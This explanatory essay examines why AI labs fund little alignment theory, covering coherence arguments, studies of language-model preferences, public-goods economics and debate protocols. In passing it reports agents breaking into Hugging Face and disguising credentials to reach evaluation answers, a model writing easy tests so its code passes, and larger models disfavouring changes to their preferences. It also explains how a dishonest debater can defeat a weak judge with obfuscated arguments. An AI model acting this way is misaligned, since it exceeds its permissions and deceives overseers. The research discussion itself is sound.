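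Theorists reply that training is becoming less likely to produce models that rely on habits. Developers increasingly reward models for completing long tasks, and fixed responses are of little use when a task keeps presenting new obstacles. This makes models more likely to develop goals, but those goals could still be narrow, short-lived or different from one conversation to the next, and researchers can't find out which by reasoning about an ideal agent.

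In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge made a more general case against working this way. He argued that people who reason without new evidence face too many possible next steps and have nothing to correct them after a wrong one. If each step in an argument has a 90% chance of being right, for instance, the chance that 20 steps are all right is only about 12%. He wrote that fields without a reliable source of evidence tend to split into rival schools that argue for decades, even when their members are very intelligent.

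Millidge supported this with the history of technology. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began to explain the limits of such engines. Apart from Einstein's general relativity, Millidge could think of almost no major advance that came from reasoning alone. He suggested deliberately creating deception and similar faults in models too weak to be dangerous, and building theory from what researchers found. Labs now do a lot of this kind of work.

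Millidge's account of error fits conceptual research better than mathematics, where mistakes mostly come from the choice of definitions or the claim that a result applies to a real system. Theorists can also point to Turing, who described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built one.

The steam engine example also raises a problem for experimenters. Millidge thought a 50-year gap between the first superintelligence and a full theory of it would probably be fatal. If lessons from weaker models did not carry over, and nobody could safely contain a stronger one for study, he thought the main hope would be to develop a general theory from existing evidence. He therefore supported theoretical work too, but wanted theorists to work closely with data.

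### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers can test some of the theorem's assumptions directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred, then repeated each question with the options in reverse order.

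Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to every event. Because models do not always give the same answer, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the standard bell curve. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better event about 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

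Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. When three events are compared in pairs, two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so random answers would be circular 25% of the time. The largest models' answers were circular less than 1% of the time. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to the expected-utility formula. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

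This is a surprisingly good result for the theory, given that nobody trained the models to meet its assumptions. But transitivity is easy to satisfy. A system that only scored each event for how pleasant it sounded, and picked the higher score, would hardly ever have circular preferences, and it could do this without trying to bring anything about.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences motivate behavior. They first repeated the measurement on seven models and found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won, and this outcome was one the model had ranked either high or low.

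If the rankings worked like goals, the models should have written better when they liked the prize more. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the entry written for the better-liked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could write better, because telling them that good work was important produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so the wording of the prize could affect the quality of their writing.

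The experiment is good evidence against treating a coherent ranking as a set of goals, at least for the models tested, which did not include the largest ones on sale. It also left out long tasks in which a model could act to bring about an outcome itself, where a goal would matter most.

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to real choices by making models do the tasks they picked. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. They also avoided tedious work, such as sorting lists, more than weaker models did. Models of all sizes avoided questions whose honest answers the user would not want to hear. The models' favourite questions were ones the researchers had designed to draw out what models write when free to write anything. A habit would explain this preference as well as a goal would.

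Wang and colleagues also mention concurrent research that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from risky choices described models' behaviour much better than their stated preferences did. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, so their measure may be coherent but still the wrong one for predicting behaviour.

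Consistency also seems to depend on how precise a question is. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. For example, someone who would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another should pay £10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers did not fit together in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. However, a model could be bad at estimating a stranger's preferences while having consistent preferences of its own.

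### A theorem that starts from competence

Some theorists have responded to these doubts by changing their assumptions. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that is good at many tasks must contain a model of its world, in the sense that one can work out how the world behaves from the agent's choices. The proof does not assume that the agent has coherent preferences or unlimited computation.

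The proof works by offering the agent carefully chosen goals. For example, suppose the agent will press a button 100 times, and each press sometimes turns on a lamp. The agent must first choose one of two goals, that the lamp lights at most k times or that it lights more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If its choice switches when k is about 30, the lamp must light on about 30% of presses, and we can infer this from its choices even if it never states a probability. Offering similar choices for every action and situation would reveal the rest of the world's rules.

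The agent can be imperfect, as long as it succeeds at every goal in a large family with a probability reasonably close to the best possible. The estimate gets more accurate as the agent gets better or can handle longer goals. An agent that is competent only at immediate goals need not contain a model of the world.

The theorem also assumes a simplified world with a finite number of situations and fixed rules, where nothing is hidden from the agent and it can reach every situation from every other. A language model working on the internet meets none of these conditions exactly. Nobody has shown that a language model is competent at every goal in such a family, either. But competence is easier to measure than ideal rationality, and developers are trying hard to increase it, so the assumption of competence should become more realistic over time.

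This answers part of Shah's objection, because the theorem covers only competent agents and the twitching robot isn't one. But it doesn't establish what a capable agent will aim for, since an agent could have an excellent model of the world and use it only to do what its user asked.

### Did the agents of 2026 bear the theory out?

The theory's most famous prediction is about instrumental goals, sub-goals that are useful for almost any aim. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess could both benefit from more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Theorists made this prediction long before anyone could test it on a capable AI system.

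This year's break-ins seem to support it. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that they seemed to have done it mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The OpenAI model that disguised a login credential was also trying to get the answers to a problem. In both cases, unauthorized access was useful for the task the agents had been given.

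One defender of coherence arguments has cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence against Shah's argument. The defender accepts that an AI could in theory have a utility function that assigns high value to going in circles, but argues that training on results removes such preferences in practice and leaves a system effective enough to break into a company. Others replied that the defender had conceded Shah's point by relying on how developers train AI rather than on the theorem alone.

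A simpler explanation for the incidents is that the agents may have learned in training that getting around restrictions tends to raise scores. The prediction covers agents with almost any aim, but these agents were all working on tests, and their training had rewarded high scores. Anthropic's experiment with training environments that rewarded cheating supports this explanation, since the resulting model behaved much worse in simulations than the company's released models. If instrumental goals followed from having almost any aim, the quality of the training environments should matter less.

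A defender of these theories could answer that good training only made the released models more reluctant to use certain means, and that a more capable model might overcome this reluctance. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train agents on very different aims, with no opportunity to cheat, and see whether they still sought access or resources they did not need for the task.

Theorists worry most about two parts of the prediction, that an AI will try to preserve itself and that it will try to keep its goals. The break-ins are weak evidence about either, since the agents were pursuing a score and no one has shown that they were protecting their own values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less favourable to having their preferences changed. Larger models were also more averse to power gained by force, while their moderate liking for other kinds of power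 did not grow with size. Given Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, these stated preferences are not a safe guide to what a model will do.

The theorists therefore deserve some credit for expecting capable agents to treat restrictions as obstacles. A lab could accept this and still see no reason to hire them, because the warning is already well known and the open questions concern which kinds of training make the behaviour more common.

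### Which theory the doubts reach

These objections are strongest against the parts of agent foundations in which researchers start with a perfectly rational agent and hope that real systems will come to resemble it. They are weaker against work on embedded agents, which drops some of those idealisations. Dewey's question about whether the results would help with an actual network still applies to that work.

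These doubts also apply to some of the work on causal diagrams, since a network that acts from habit might never exploit an incentive that a diagram reveals. The diagram can still help a developer who wants to remove the incentive in case the network learns to exploit it.

Complexity theorists who study oversight only need models to be good at a defined game, such as debate, and researchers can measure how well a model plays. They don't need to assume that the model has coherent preferences about the world.

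These doubts barely apply to the mathematics of trained networks, because its theorists start from the networks that labs build. Millidge's argument is a reason to do more of this work, since he expects the study of neural networks to lead to a general theory of intelligence, much as the study of steam engines led to thermodynamics. A manager who shared all the doubts of Dewey, Shah and Millidge would have good reason not to hire a decision theorist, but would need some other reason to turn away a complexity theorist or someone who studies how networks learn.

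## Theory as a public good that companies underfund

A company might believe that a complexity theorist's work would be extremely valuable and still refuse to pay for it, because nearly all of the value would go to other people. Economists have made this argument about basic research since around 1960. If it applies to alignment, labs might hire few theorists no matter how useful their work was.

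### Why businesses pay for too little basic research

A public good is something that its owner cannot easily stop others from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published theorem is close to a perfect example. If OpenAI paid a mathematician for two years to prove that some method of supervision works, Anthropic could use the proof as soon as it was published, without paying OpenAI.

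The economist Richard Nelson described the problem in a 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". A company compares the cost of research with the revenue it expects to earn, and leaves out what everyone else gains. This does little harm when the research leads to a product that the company can patent. But basic research often produces unexpected results, and the people who can use them may be in another industry. Nelson therefore expected companies with many different products to do more basic research, since they were more likely to find a use for an unexpected result.

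Kenneth Arrow reached a similar conclusion. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect businesses to underinvest in research:

- Research is risky, and a company can't easily insure itself against failing to discover something, because the insurance would weaken its reason to try.
- The company can capture only part of the benefit. Economists call the share that it keeps the appropriability of the research.
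- Information costs very little to share. Society gains most when everyone can use it free of charge, but then there are no sales to pay for the research.

Suppose a company's tests reveal that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal at high heat benefits from the tests. So does an inventor who decides to test related metals, and anyone who uses what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could make all these people pay. Arrow thought the problem was worst for basic research, whose results are useful only to other researchers.

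Theorists can't easily get around this by selling theorems to the labs. Arrow pointed out that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying.

### Two invented projects

A simple model shows how a lab could value theory highly and still not fund it. The lab pays for a project only if

sV + R > C

where V is the project's total benefit to everyone, s is the share of that benefit the lab keeps, R is any side benefit to the lab, such as a better reputation, and C is the cost. The figures below are invented.

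| | Total benefit (V) | Share kept (s) | Side benefit (R) | Cost (C) | Lab's return (sV + R) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100 | 5% | 1 | 10 | 6 | Refuse |
| Experiment | 40 | 40% | 1 | 10 | 17 | Fund |

The lab turns down the theory project because it would lose 4 units on it, even though the project is worth two and a half times as much to the world as the experiment. Its managers could make this choice even if they agreed with every number in the table.

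The lab would fund the theory if it could keep more than 9% of the benefit, or if someone outside the company contributed a little over 4 units towards the cost. Labs could also share the cost of a project that none of them would fund alone. If three labs would each keep 5% of the benefit and each paid a third of the cost, each would spend 3.3 units and get back at least 5.

But each lab would do even better if the other two paid. A lab that dropped out would still get its 5 units, and the other two would each have to spend 5 units to get about 5 back. Nelson suggested cooperative industry laboratories as one solution, and Arrow suggested research institutes that industries, governments and philanthropists would finance.

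### When other people bear the harm

Companies have a second reason to underfund research on catastrophic risk. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, however much damage its AI does, so most of the harm from a large enough catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

Suppose a project costs 1 unit and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The catastrophe would cost the world 10,000 units and the company 100. The project's expected benefit is 10 units for the world but 0.1 for the company, so the company has no financial reason to fund it.

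Companies would underfund experiments as much as theory if both were useful only for preventing catastrophes. But many experiments also help with smaller failures, and the company bears a larger share of the harm from those. A better sandbox might prevent an embarrassing break-in next month as well as a disaster in five years. A theory of how a superintelligent system would generalise might help only with the disaster.

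In their analysis of business incentives, Delaney and colleagues expected research on power-seeking AI to do less for a company's reputation than work on the risks of existing models, because most of the danger from power-seeking AI lies in the future. They thought legal liability for serious accidents could give companies a reason to stop their systems from seeking power. That incentive would be weaker for a catastrophe that cost more than the company could pay.

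An AI company's leaders and staff would also suffer in a global catastrophe, which may make them more careful than the company's financial incentives alone would. This doesn't remove the problem, because they would bear only a tiny part of the total harm.

### Missing cancer drugs

It is hard to find evidence of research that companies should have done but didn't. If nobody has developed a drug, the reason might be a lack of customers or a scientific obstacle. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses cancer trials to separate these explanations.

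American regulators usually want evidence that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer. Researchers can get this evidence quickly for advanced cancers, because many of the patients will die soon without a better treatment. For early cancers, it can take well over a decade. A private company paid for a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

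The economists collected records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. They found nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, where the five-year survival rate is about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, where it is about 70%. Only around 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

Those counts could mean that early cancers offer fewer promising ideas. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at cancers for which researchers can use an early sign that a treatment works, called a surrogate endpoint. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) gives the example of leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators routinely accept blood cell counts, so trials can be short even if patients live for a long time. Among cancers with surrogate endpoints, longer survival was not associated with less research, so the delay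 probably explains much of the shortage elsewhere.

According to IFP, an American think tank, the study found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. It also estimated that cutting a year from the time a drug takes to reach the market would increase research investment by 7–23%.

Long delays discouraged public funders too, but discouraged companies significantly more. All six preventive treatments that American regulators had approved relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost a total of about 890,000 years of life because of delays. *What inventions are we missing?* (Williams, 2019) puts the loss at 1.07 years per patient. At $100,000 per year of life, their total loss was worth about $89 billion.

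This is good evidence that companies neglect slow research, but weaker evidence that they underfund public goods. Budish and colleagues considered two causes and could not tell which mattered more. Managers may be too impatient, or patents may expire too soon after a slow product reaches the market, because companies usually file them at the time of invention. Patent expiry hardly matters for a theorem about AI agents, which a lab would probably not patent at all. But managers could easily be too impatient to fund work on one, and a lab has even less reason to be patient if it can't own the result.

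The blood cancer example also suggests that theorists would find it easier to get long-term funding if they had an early sign of progress that funders trusted. Predictions about small networks could provide that sign for the mathematics of trained networks, but agent foundations has no obvious equivalent.

### When rivals use the research

Companies that publish science offer a closer test of the public-good argument. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) covers 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers and about 800,000 scientific publications between 1980 and 2015. The study counted a citation to a company's paper as internal use if it came from the company's own patent, and as a spillover if it came from a rival's.

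Companies published more when they were likely to use the science in their own patents, and less when rivals were likely to use it. A company's scientific output was also associated with a higher market value, more so if the company used the science itself and less so if rivals used it.

Arora and colleagues don't claim that these relationships are causal, but they compared each company with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on fixed differences between companies. They also used changes in tax credits that affected how much rivals patented for reasons unrelated to the company's research. A patent citation is still an imperfect sign that anyone learned something from a paper.

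Their best-known example is Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com used discoveries made there that Xerox failed to turn into products. But the centre also developed the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business and repaid the investment, at least for a while.

Companies' incentive to do science has since weakened. The American Economic Association reports that in 1990 a company's own patents cited its research about as often as rivals' patents did, but by 2015 rivals' patents were twice as likely to cite it. In the final version of the study, published in 2021, Arora and colleagues concluded that companies were likely to reduce research as a share of their research and development spending as they became more sensitive to rivals using their science.

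This evidence supports the idea that companies care who benefits from their research, but it does not clearly support the claim that they would prefer experiments to theory. In the simple model, benefits to other people make no difference to the lab, but if those people are competitors, their gain can cost the lab money. If publishing the hypothetical experiment led customers worth 8 units to move to rivals, the lab's return would fall from 17 units to 9, and it would no longer want to fund and publish the work.

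A lab is unlikely to lose customers by publishing a theorem about embedded agents, so the fear of losing them is a stronger reason not to publish useful experiments. A lab can still run those experiments and keep the results secret, which is a large part of why they are worth funding.

### Safety experiments are public goods too

The public-good argument also applies to many safety experiments, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish them for anyone to read. If the lab kept only 5% of the benefit of the invented experiment, its return would be 3 units and it would refuse that project too. The model predicts a preference for experiments only if the lab keeps a larger share of their benefit than of theory's, or gets larger side benefits from them.

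A lab can keep more of the benefit when it runs experiments. An experiment on Gemini gives Google DeepMind information about Gemini, which is worth more to Google DeepMind than to anyone else even after publication. The team also gains code, data and practical experience that don't fit into a paper. A rival that wants to repeat the work on its own model has to rebuild some of this at its own expense, whereas a reader who understands a proof has everything the prover had. And if a method is commercially important, the lab can leave the details out of the paper.

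Companies can still profit from some theory. If a mathematician at a lab found a formula that halved the cost of training, the lab would keep it secret and might capture most of the benefit for years. Some research on the mathematics of trained networks could produce results like this. A complexity theorist's proof about debate is partly a public good. At present it helps everyone equally, but it would be more useful to a lab that trained its models through debate. Agent foundations fits the public-good argument best, because its results are general, take a long time to find, and have little use in any particular product.

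Interpretability is a problem for the argument that companies underfund research others can use. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability research relatively safe to publish and thought academics might be particularly well suited to it, because they can improve its techniques without the largest models. Academics and rival companies can therefore use much of what the labs discover, yet the labs have paid for a lot of this research.

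The likely explanation is that interpretability has larger side benefits. It produces striking results that attract recruits, and it might help a company satisfy a regulator or understand its own model. This makes R at least as important as s. If a lab's managers thought interpretability was better for the company's reputation, the lab would prefer it to agent foundations even if it gave away both kinds of research. That preference would have little to do with theorems being free to copy.

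### Why companies do some basic research anyway

Companies do far more research than a simple reading of Nelson and Arrow would suggest. American businesses funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, or 43% of the national total, according to Arora and colleagues. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1990 that one reason companies spend their own money on research is that they often need to do it to benefit from the research of others.

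Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability "absorptive capacity". A lab with no complexity theorists might not notice that a university had solved a problem it cared about, or might misunderstand the conditions under which the solution worked. A lab that expected to rely on outside theory would therefore have a reason to hire at least a few theorists, though fewer than if it planned to develop the theory itself. This is consistent with the small numbers at the labs.

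Companies also use research to attract staff, since many scientists want to publish and to work on questions that interest them. Publishing can also impress investors, customers and regulators. For the lab to fund the invented theory project, these side benefits would have to rise from 1 unit to more than 5. That seems unlikely for agent foundations, since the labs are mainly trying to recruit engineers and experimenters.

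Theory can also grow out of a company's own experiments. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, recalls that William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor device that worked as an amplifier, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realised that the existing theory was wrong or incomplete, and his work on a better one led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson had partly believed when he wrote his 1959 paper that basic researchers gave little thought to practical uses, but the history of the transistor changed his mind. A frontier lab whose models keep behaving in unexpected ways has a similar reason to pay for theory, though probably for a theory of trained networks rather than of ideal agents.

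American companies have done research that universities neglected. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* examines the 1920s and 1930s, when inventions increasingly depended on science but American universities lagged behind Europe's. Companies were more likely to invest in research if they relied on subjects in which American universities were weak, especially if the companies were large and had few competitors, because they could then keep more of the benefit. Frontier AI also has a few large companies, and alignment theory is underdeveloped in universities. This precedent suggests that the labs would fund alignment theory if they thought their products depended on it.

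Nelson's point about companies with many products gives a weaker prediction, that Google would fund more theory than Anthropic or OpenAI because it sells a wider range of things. Of the three companies, only Google has an AI lab with a team whose name clearly suggests theory. But three companies are too few to support much of a conclusion, and Google DeepMind's longer history as a research laboratory could explain the difference just as well.

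### What a mission should change

The labs also say that they care about more than profit. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for the founders of all three. One can add such values to the model. Let w be the weight that a lab gives to a benefit for other people, compared with the same benefit for itself. It then funds a project if

(s + w(1 − s))V + R > C

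A purely commercial lab has a w of 0, and one that cares equally about everyone has a w of 1. With the earlier numbers, the lab would fund the theory project if w were more than about 0.04, so it would only have to care about other people about 4% as much as itself.

If the lab could do only one of the two projects, it would need to care more to choose the theory. The experiment returns 17 + 24w and the theory 6 + 95w, so the theory returns more once w is above about 0.15. That is still a modest amount of concern for a company whose stated purpose is to make AI go well for the world.

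If the labs believed that alignment theory was enormously valuable, even a weak commitment to their missions should have led them to hire more theorists. Either they don't value it that highly, their missions have very little influence on hiring, or they expect someone else to do the work. The first explanation comes back to doubts about the theory itself. The third would be a good reason for the labs to focus on experiments, where they have a comparative advantage, but only if outsiders are actually doing the theory.

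### Who else pays for theory

Arrow concluded that governments and other bodies that don't depend on profit would have to finance research, and in his day they already did most basic research. A charity or government can judge a project by its total benefit, V, and ignore how much it could keep. If companies avoid theory only because they can't profit from it, we would expect theory to make up a much larger share of alignment research outside companies than inside them.

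Governments have funded some theoretical alignment research. Delaney and colleagues report that ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to produce AI systems with formal proofs that their risks are below a certain level. That is more than MIRI's total budget from 2019 to 2023. But a researcher who studies the definition of agency might not qualify for this funding. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds theorists, including through its Alignment Project grant scheme.

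Public funders have their own biases. Charles Hitch, Arrow's colleague at the RAND Corporation, argued that governments tended to avoid risky research and centralise too many decisions. An official who funds a ten-year programme with no results may find it as hard to defend as a company manager would.

Universities already employ people who study complexity theory and the mathematics of neural networks. Those subjects have departments, journals and students, so a professor can work on an alignment problem without a special post. In his 2006 essay, Nelson criticised economists for treating universities as merely a response to market failures. He thought that understanding what research universities do required looking at how they and scientific communities work. A university will take on a subject that companies neglect only if its staff recognise the work as part of their field, which helps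 explain why agent foundations has so little academic support. Few academics were qualified even to review MIRI's papers.

Agent foundations has therefore depended mostly on donors such as Open Philanthropy, which supported MIRI despite having doubts about MIRI's research. The 2025 staff estimates include only about a dozen theorists. They exclude academics and some independent researchers, but the small number still suggests that outsiders have not made up for the labs' lack of interest.

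MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 because progress was too slow. As a non-profit, it had no need to make money from theorems, so its decision isn't an example of the funding problem. The closure did leave researchers such as Abram Demski needing grants, and a rich donor who valued their work could have paid their salaries without worrying about whether they could profit from the results.

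Non-profits and donors as a whole also put most of their effort into experiments. The public-good argument can't explain this, because they lose nothing when others use their results for free. They may share the labs' doubts about theory or find it just as hard to judge. Labs could still prefer experiments more strongly because they can't profit from theorems, especially in agent foundations. But something else must be discouraging theory among labs, non-profits and donors alike.

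More outside funding might also help the labs less than one would hope. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, studied how companies respond to university research in the United States, using changes in federal research budgets that depended on which politicians sat on the relevant congressional subcommittees. The paper found that university research affected the research of established companies only when it came as an invention or through scientists with doctorates. If AI companies behave the same way, a theorem that nobody has turned into a usable method may have little effect on a lab until the lab hires someone who understands it.

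## Theoretical work the labs have done or paid for

All three labs have employed theorists, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid for theory elsewhere. The longest-running example is AI debate, which began at OpenAI in 2018 and continued at Google DeepMind. Since the labs have many reasons to avoid theory, these exceptions suggest which kinds they will still pay for.

### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems by having them take turns making short statements about a question, then rewarding the one that a human judge thought had given the most true and useful information.

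Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong debaters think will settle the question, not every argument about every destination.

To find out how much such a judge could learn, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a computer program that must finish in a reasonable time. The range of questions it can settle grows with the number of turns:

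- With no debate, the program can settle only questions that it can solve by itself (the class P).
- If one AI system can propose a solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, as with a large Sudoku (NP).
- If a second system can object once, the program can settle questions of the form "is there a move that works against every reply?"
- If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the program can settle everything in PSPACE.

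Counting primes shows how a long debate works. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

Irving and colleagues described these results only as analogies. Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they said only experiments could show whether this holds for real people and models. They ran one small experiment, in which two systems argued about a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But unlike a language model, which can lie about almost anything, the debaters could not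 lie about a pixel.

### Making honesty affordable

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all at Google DeepMind in 2023, removed the 2018 theorem's need for an honest debater with unlimited computation. They treated human judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. Several famous theorems about checking a powerful computer's work fail when the work depends on a black box, but the paper shows that a weak judge can still check such work if two systems compete.

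Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice does the task and writes down every step.
2. Bob reads it all and either accepts it or picks out one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

If the task has T steps, an honest debater does work roughly proportional to T log T. The number of human judgements does not grow with T, so a thousand-page contract needs no more of them than a one-page contract.

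A second theorem allows for judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because she thinks it has a clear flaw. She has to estimate what share of people would agree with her, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, the organisers ask a group of human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

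This version works only if small errors in these estimates do not affect the final answer too much. The number of human judgements grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the answer is to those errors. For a task of 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, the method saves human effort only if K is well below 100.

Both theorems cover only work that a person could check by reading the whole argument, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions, as real judges often are.

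### The obfuscated-arguments problem

Writing down every step takes a lot of work. In the prime-counting debate, Alice doesn't have to do it, because she and Bob only examine the part they disagree about. But OpenAI found a serious flaw in this shortcut through experiments with people.

Irving described the experiments in a June 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, asked people to debate physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the background. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she could not fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who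 knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains the problem with an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not itself prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She splits the possible factors into five ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these five claims is false, but not which. If exactly one is false and he guesses, he has a one-in-five chance of choosing it. He then has to guess again when Alice splits that range, so after three rounds his chance of having chosen the false claim every time is 0.8%.

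Irving says the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help people supervise AI, including Constitutional AI. It took an experiment to find the problem, which is a good reason to employ theorists near experimenters. Barnes's results gave the theorists a well-defined problem to work on for years.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the newer protocol, Bob no longer has to find the mistake. He only estimates how likely each of Alice's smaller claims is to be true, and she bets that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, her score is

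score = truth − estimate

where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If she says it is too high, the sign is reversed.

Suppose again that one of Alice's five claims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She also gains nothing on average if she says it is too high. If Alice could work out which claim was false, Bob could too, because the theorem lets him use a little more computation than she does.

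A real debate has several rounds. In every round but the last, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for a claim with his own estimates for its parts. The last round uses human judgement. If Bob keeps giving false estimates to an honest Alice, he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge. The stakes rise each round, so when he does, Alice wins back more than she has lost.

Under the theorem, an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities can't change the conclusion much. A dishonest Alice can't profit on average, even if her argument is unstable. A lab could therefore use Alice's average score to tell whether the training had worked.

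The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are right, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. "Most studies find that this drug works" is fairly stable if two-thirds of them do, since critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to produce a tie. An argument with many steps is much less stable if a single mistake would ruin it.

The guarantees may also be too weak to use in practice. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed score also shrinks quickly as the debate gets longer. In a three-round debate about claims as stable as the one about the drug, it is only 1/256, a difference that might be hard to detect in training.

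The first version of the main theorem, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.

Nobody knows whether the protocol would work with frontier models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models' accuracy declines after only a couple of turns of adversarial argument.

### Who paid for debate theory

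Three OpenAI employees wrote "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), and all of them had left the company by early 2021. Google DeepMind then paid for "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2023). By 2025 Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AISI, while Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still at Google DeepMind, so a company and a government shared the cost of the work on prover-estimator debate.

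Theoretical work on debate has continued. Brown-Cohen, Irving and four others wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), and the Australian government supported *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Public money has become more important, but Google DeepMind has employed debate theorists for at least three years.

In 2026 Irving left AISI and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory with experiments. It hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them easier access to models. They decided against it partly because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment turned out to be very hard. They also thought lab researchers who hope to pursue a different approach tend to get drawn into urgent work on current systems.

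Irving says that the labs do "hardly any" theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments succeed. He says they used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but have not started for cultural and historical reasons. He is raising money for an organisation that depends on this being true, but few people are in a better position to know, since he has worked at two of the three labs.

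### Causal incentives, superposition and watermarks

Google DeepMind has also paid for research on causal models of incentives, much of it with university co-authors. In a 2024 paper, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. That result was a step towards the 2025 theorem on world models.

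This kind of analysis can also suggest ways to train models. Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote a 2022 paper on removing unwanted incentives, later worked on MONA, a training method that rewards each step according to whether an overseer approves of it in advance and ignores any reward that arrives later. Training then doesn't reinforce tricks that would earn reward only several steps later. In one test, ordinary training taught a model to write easy tests for its own code so that it could pass them later, and MONA prevented this.

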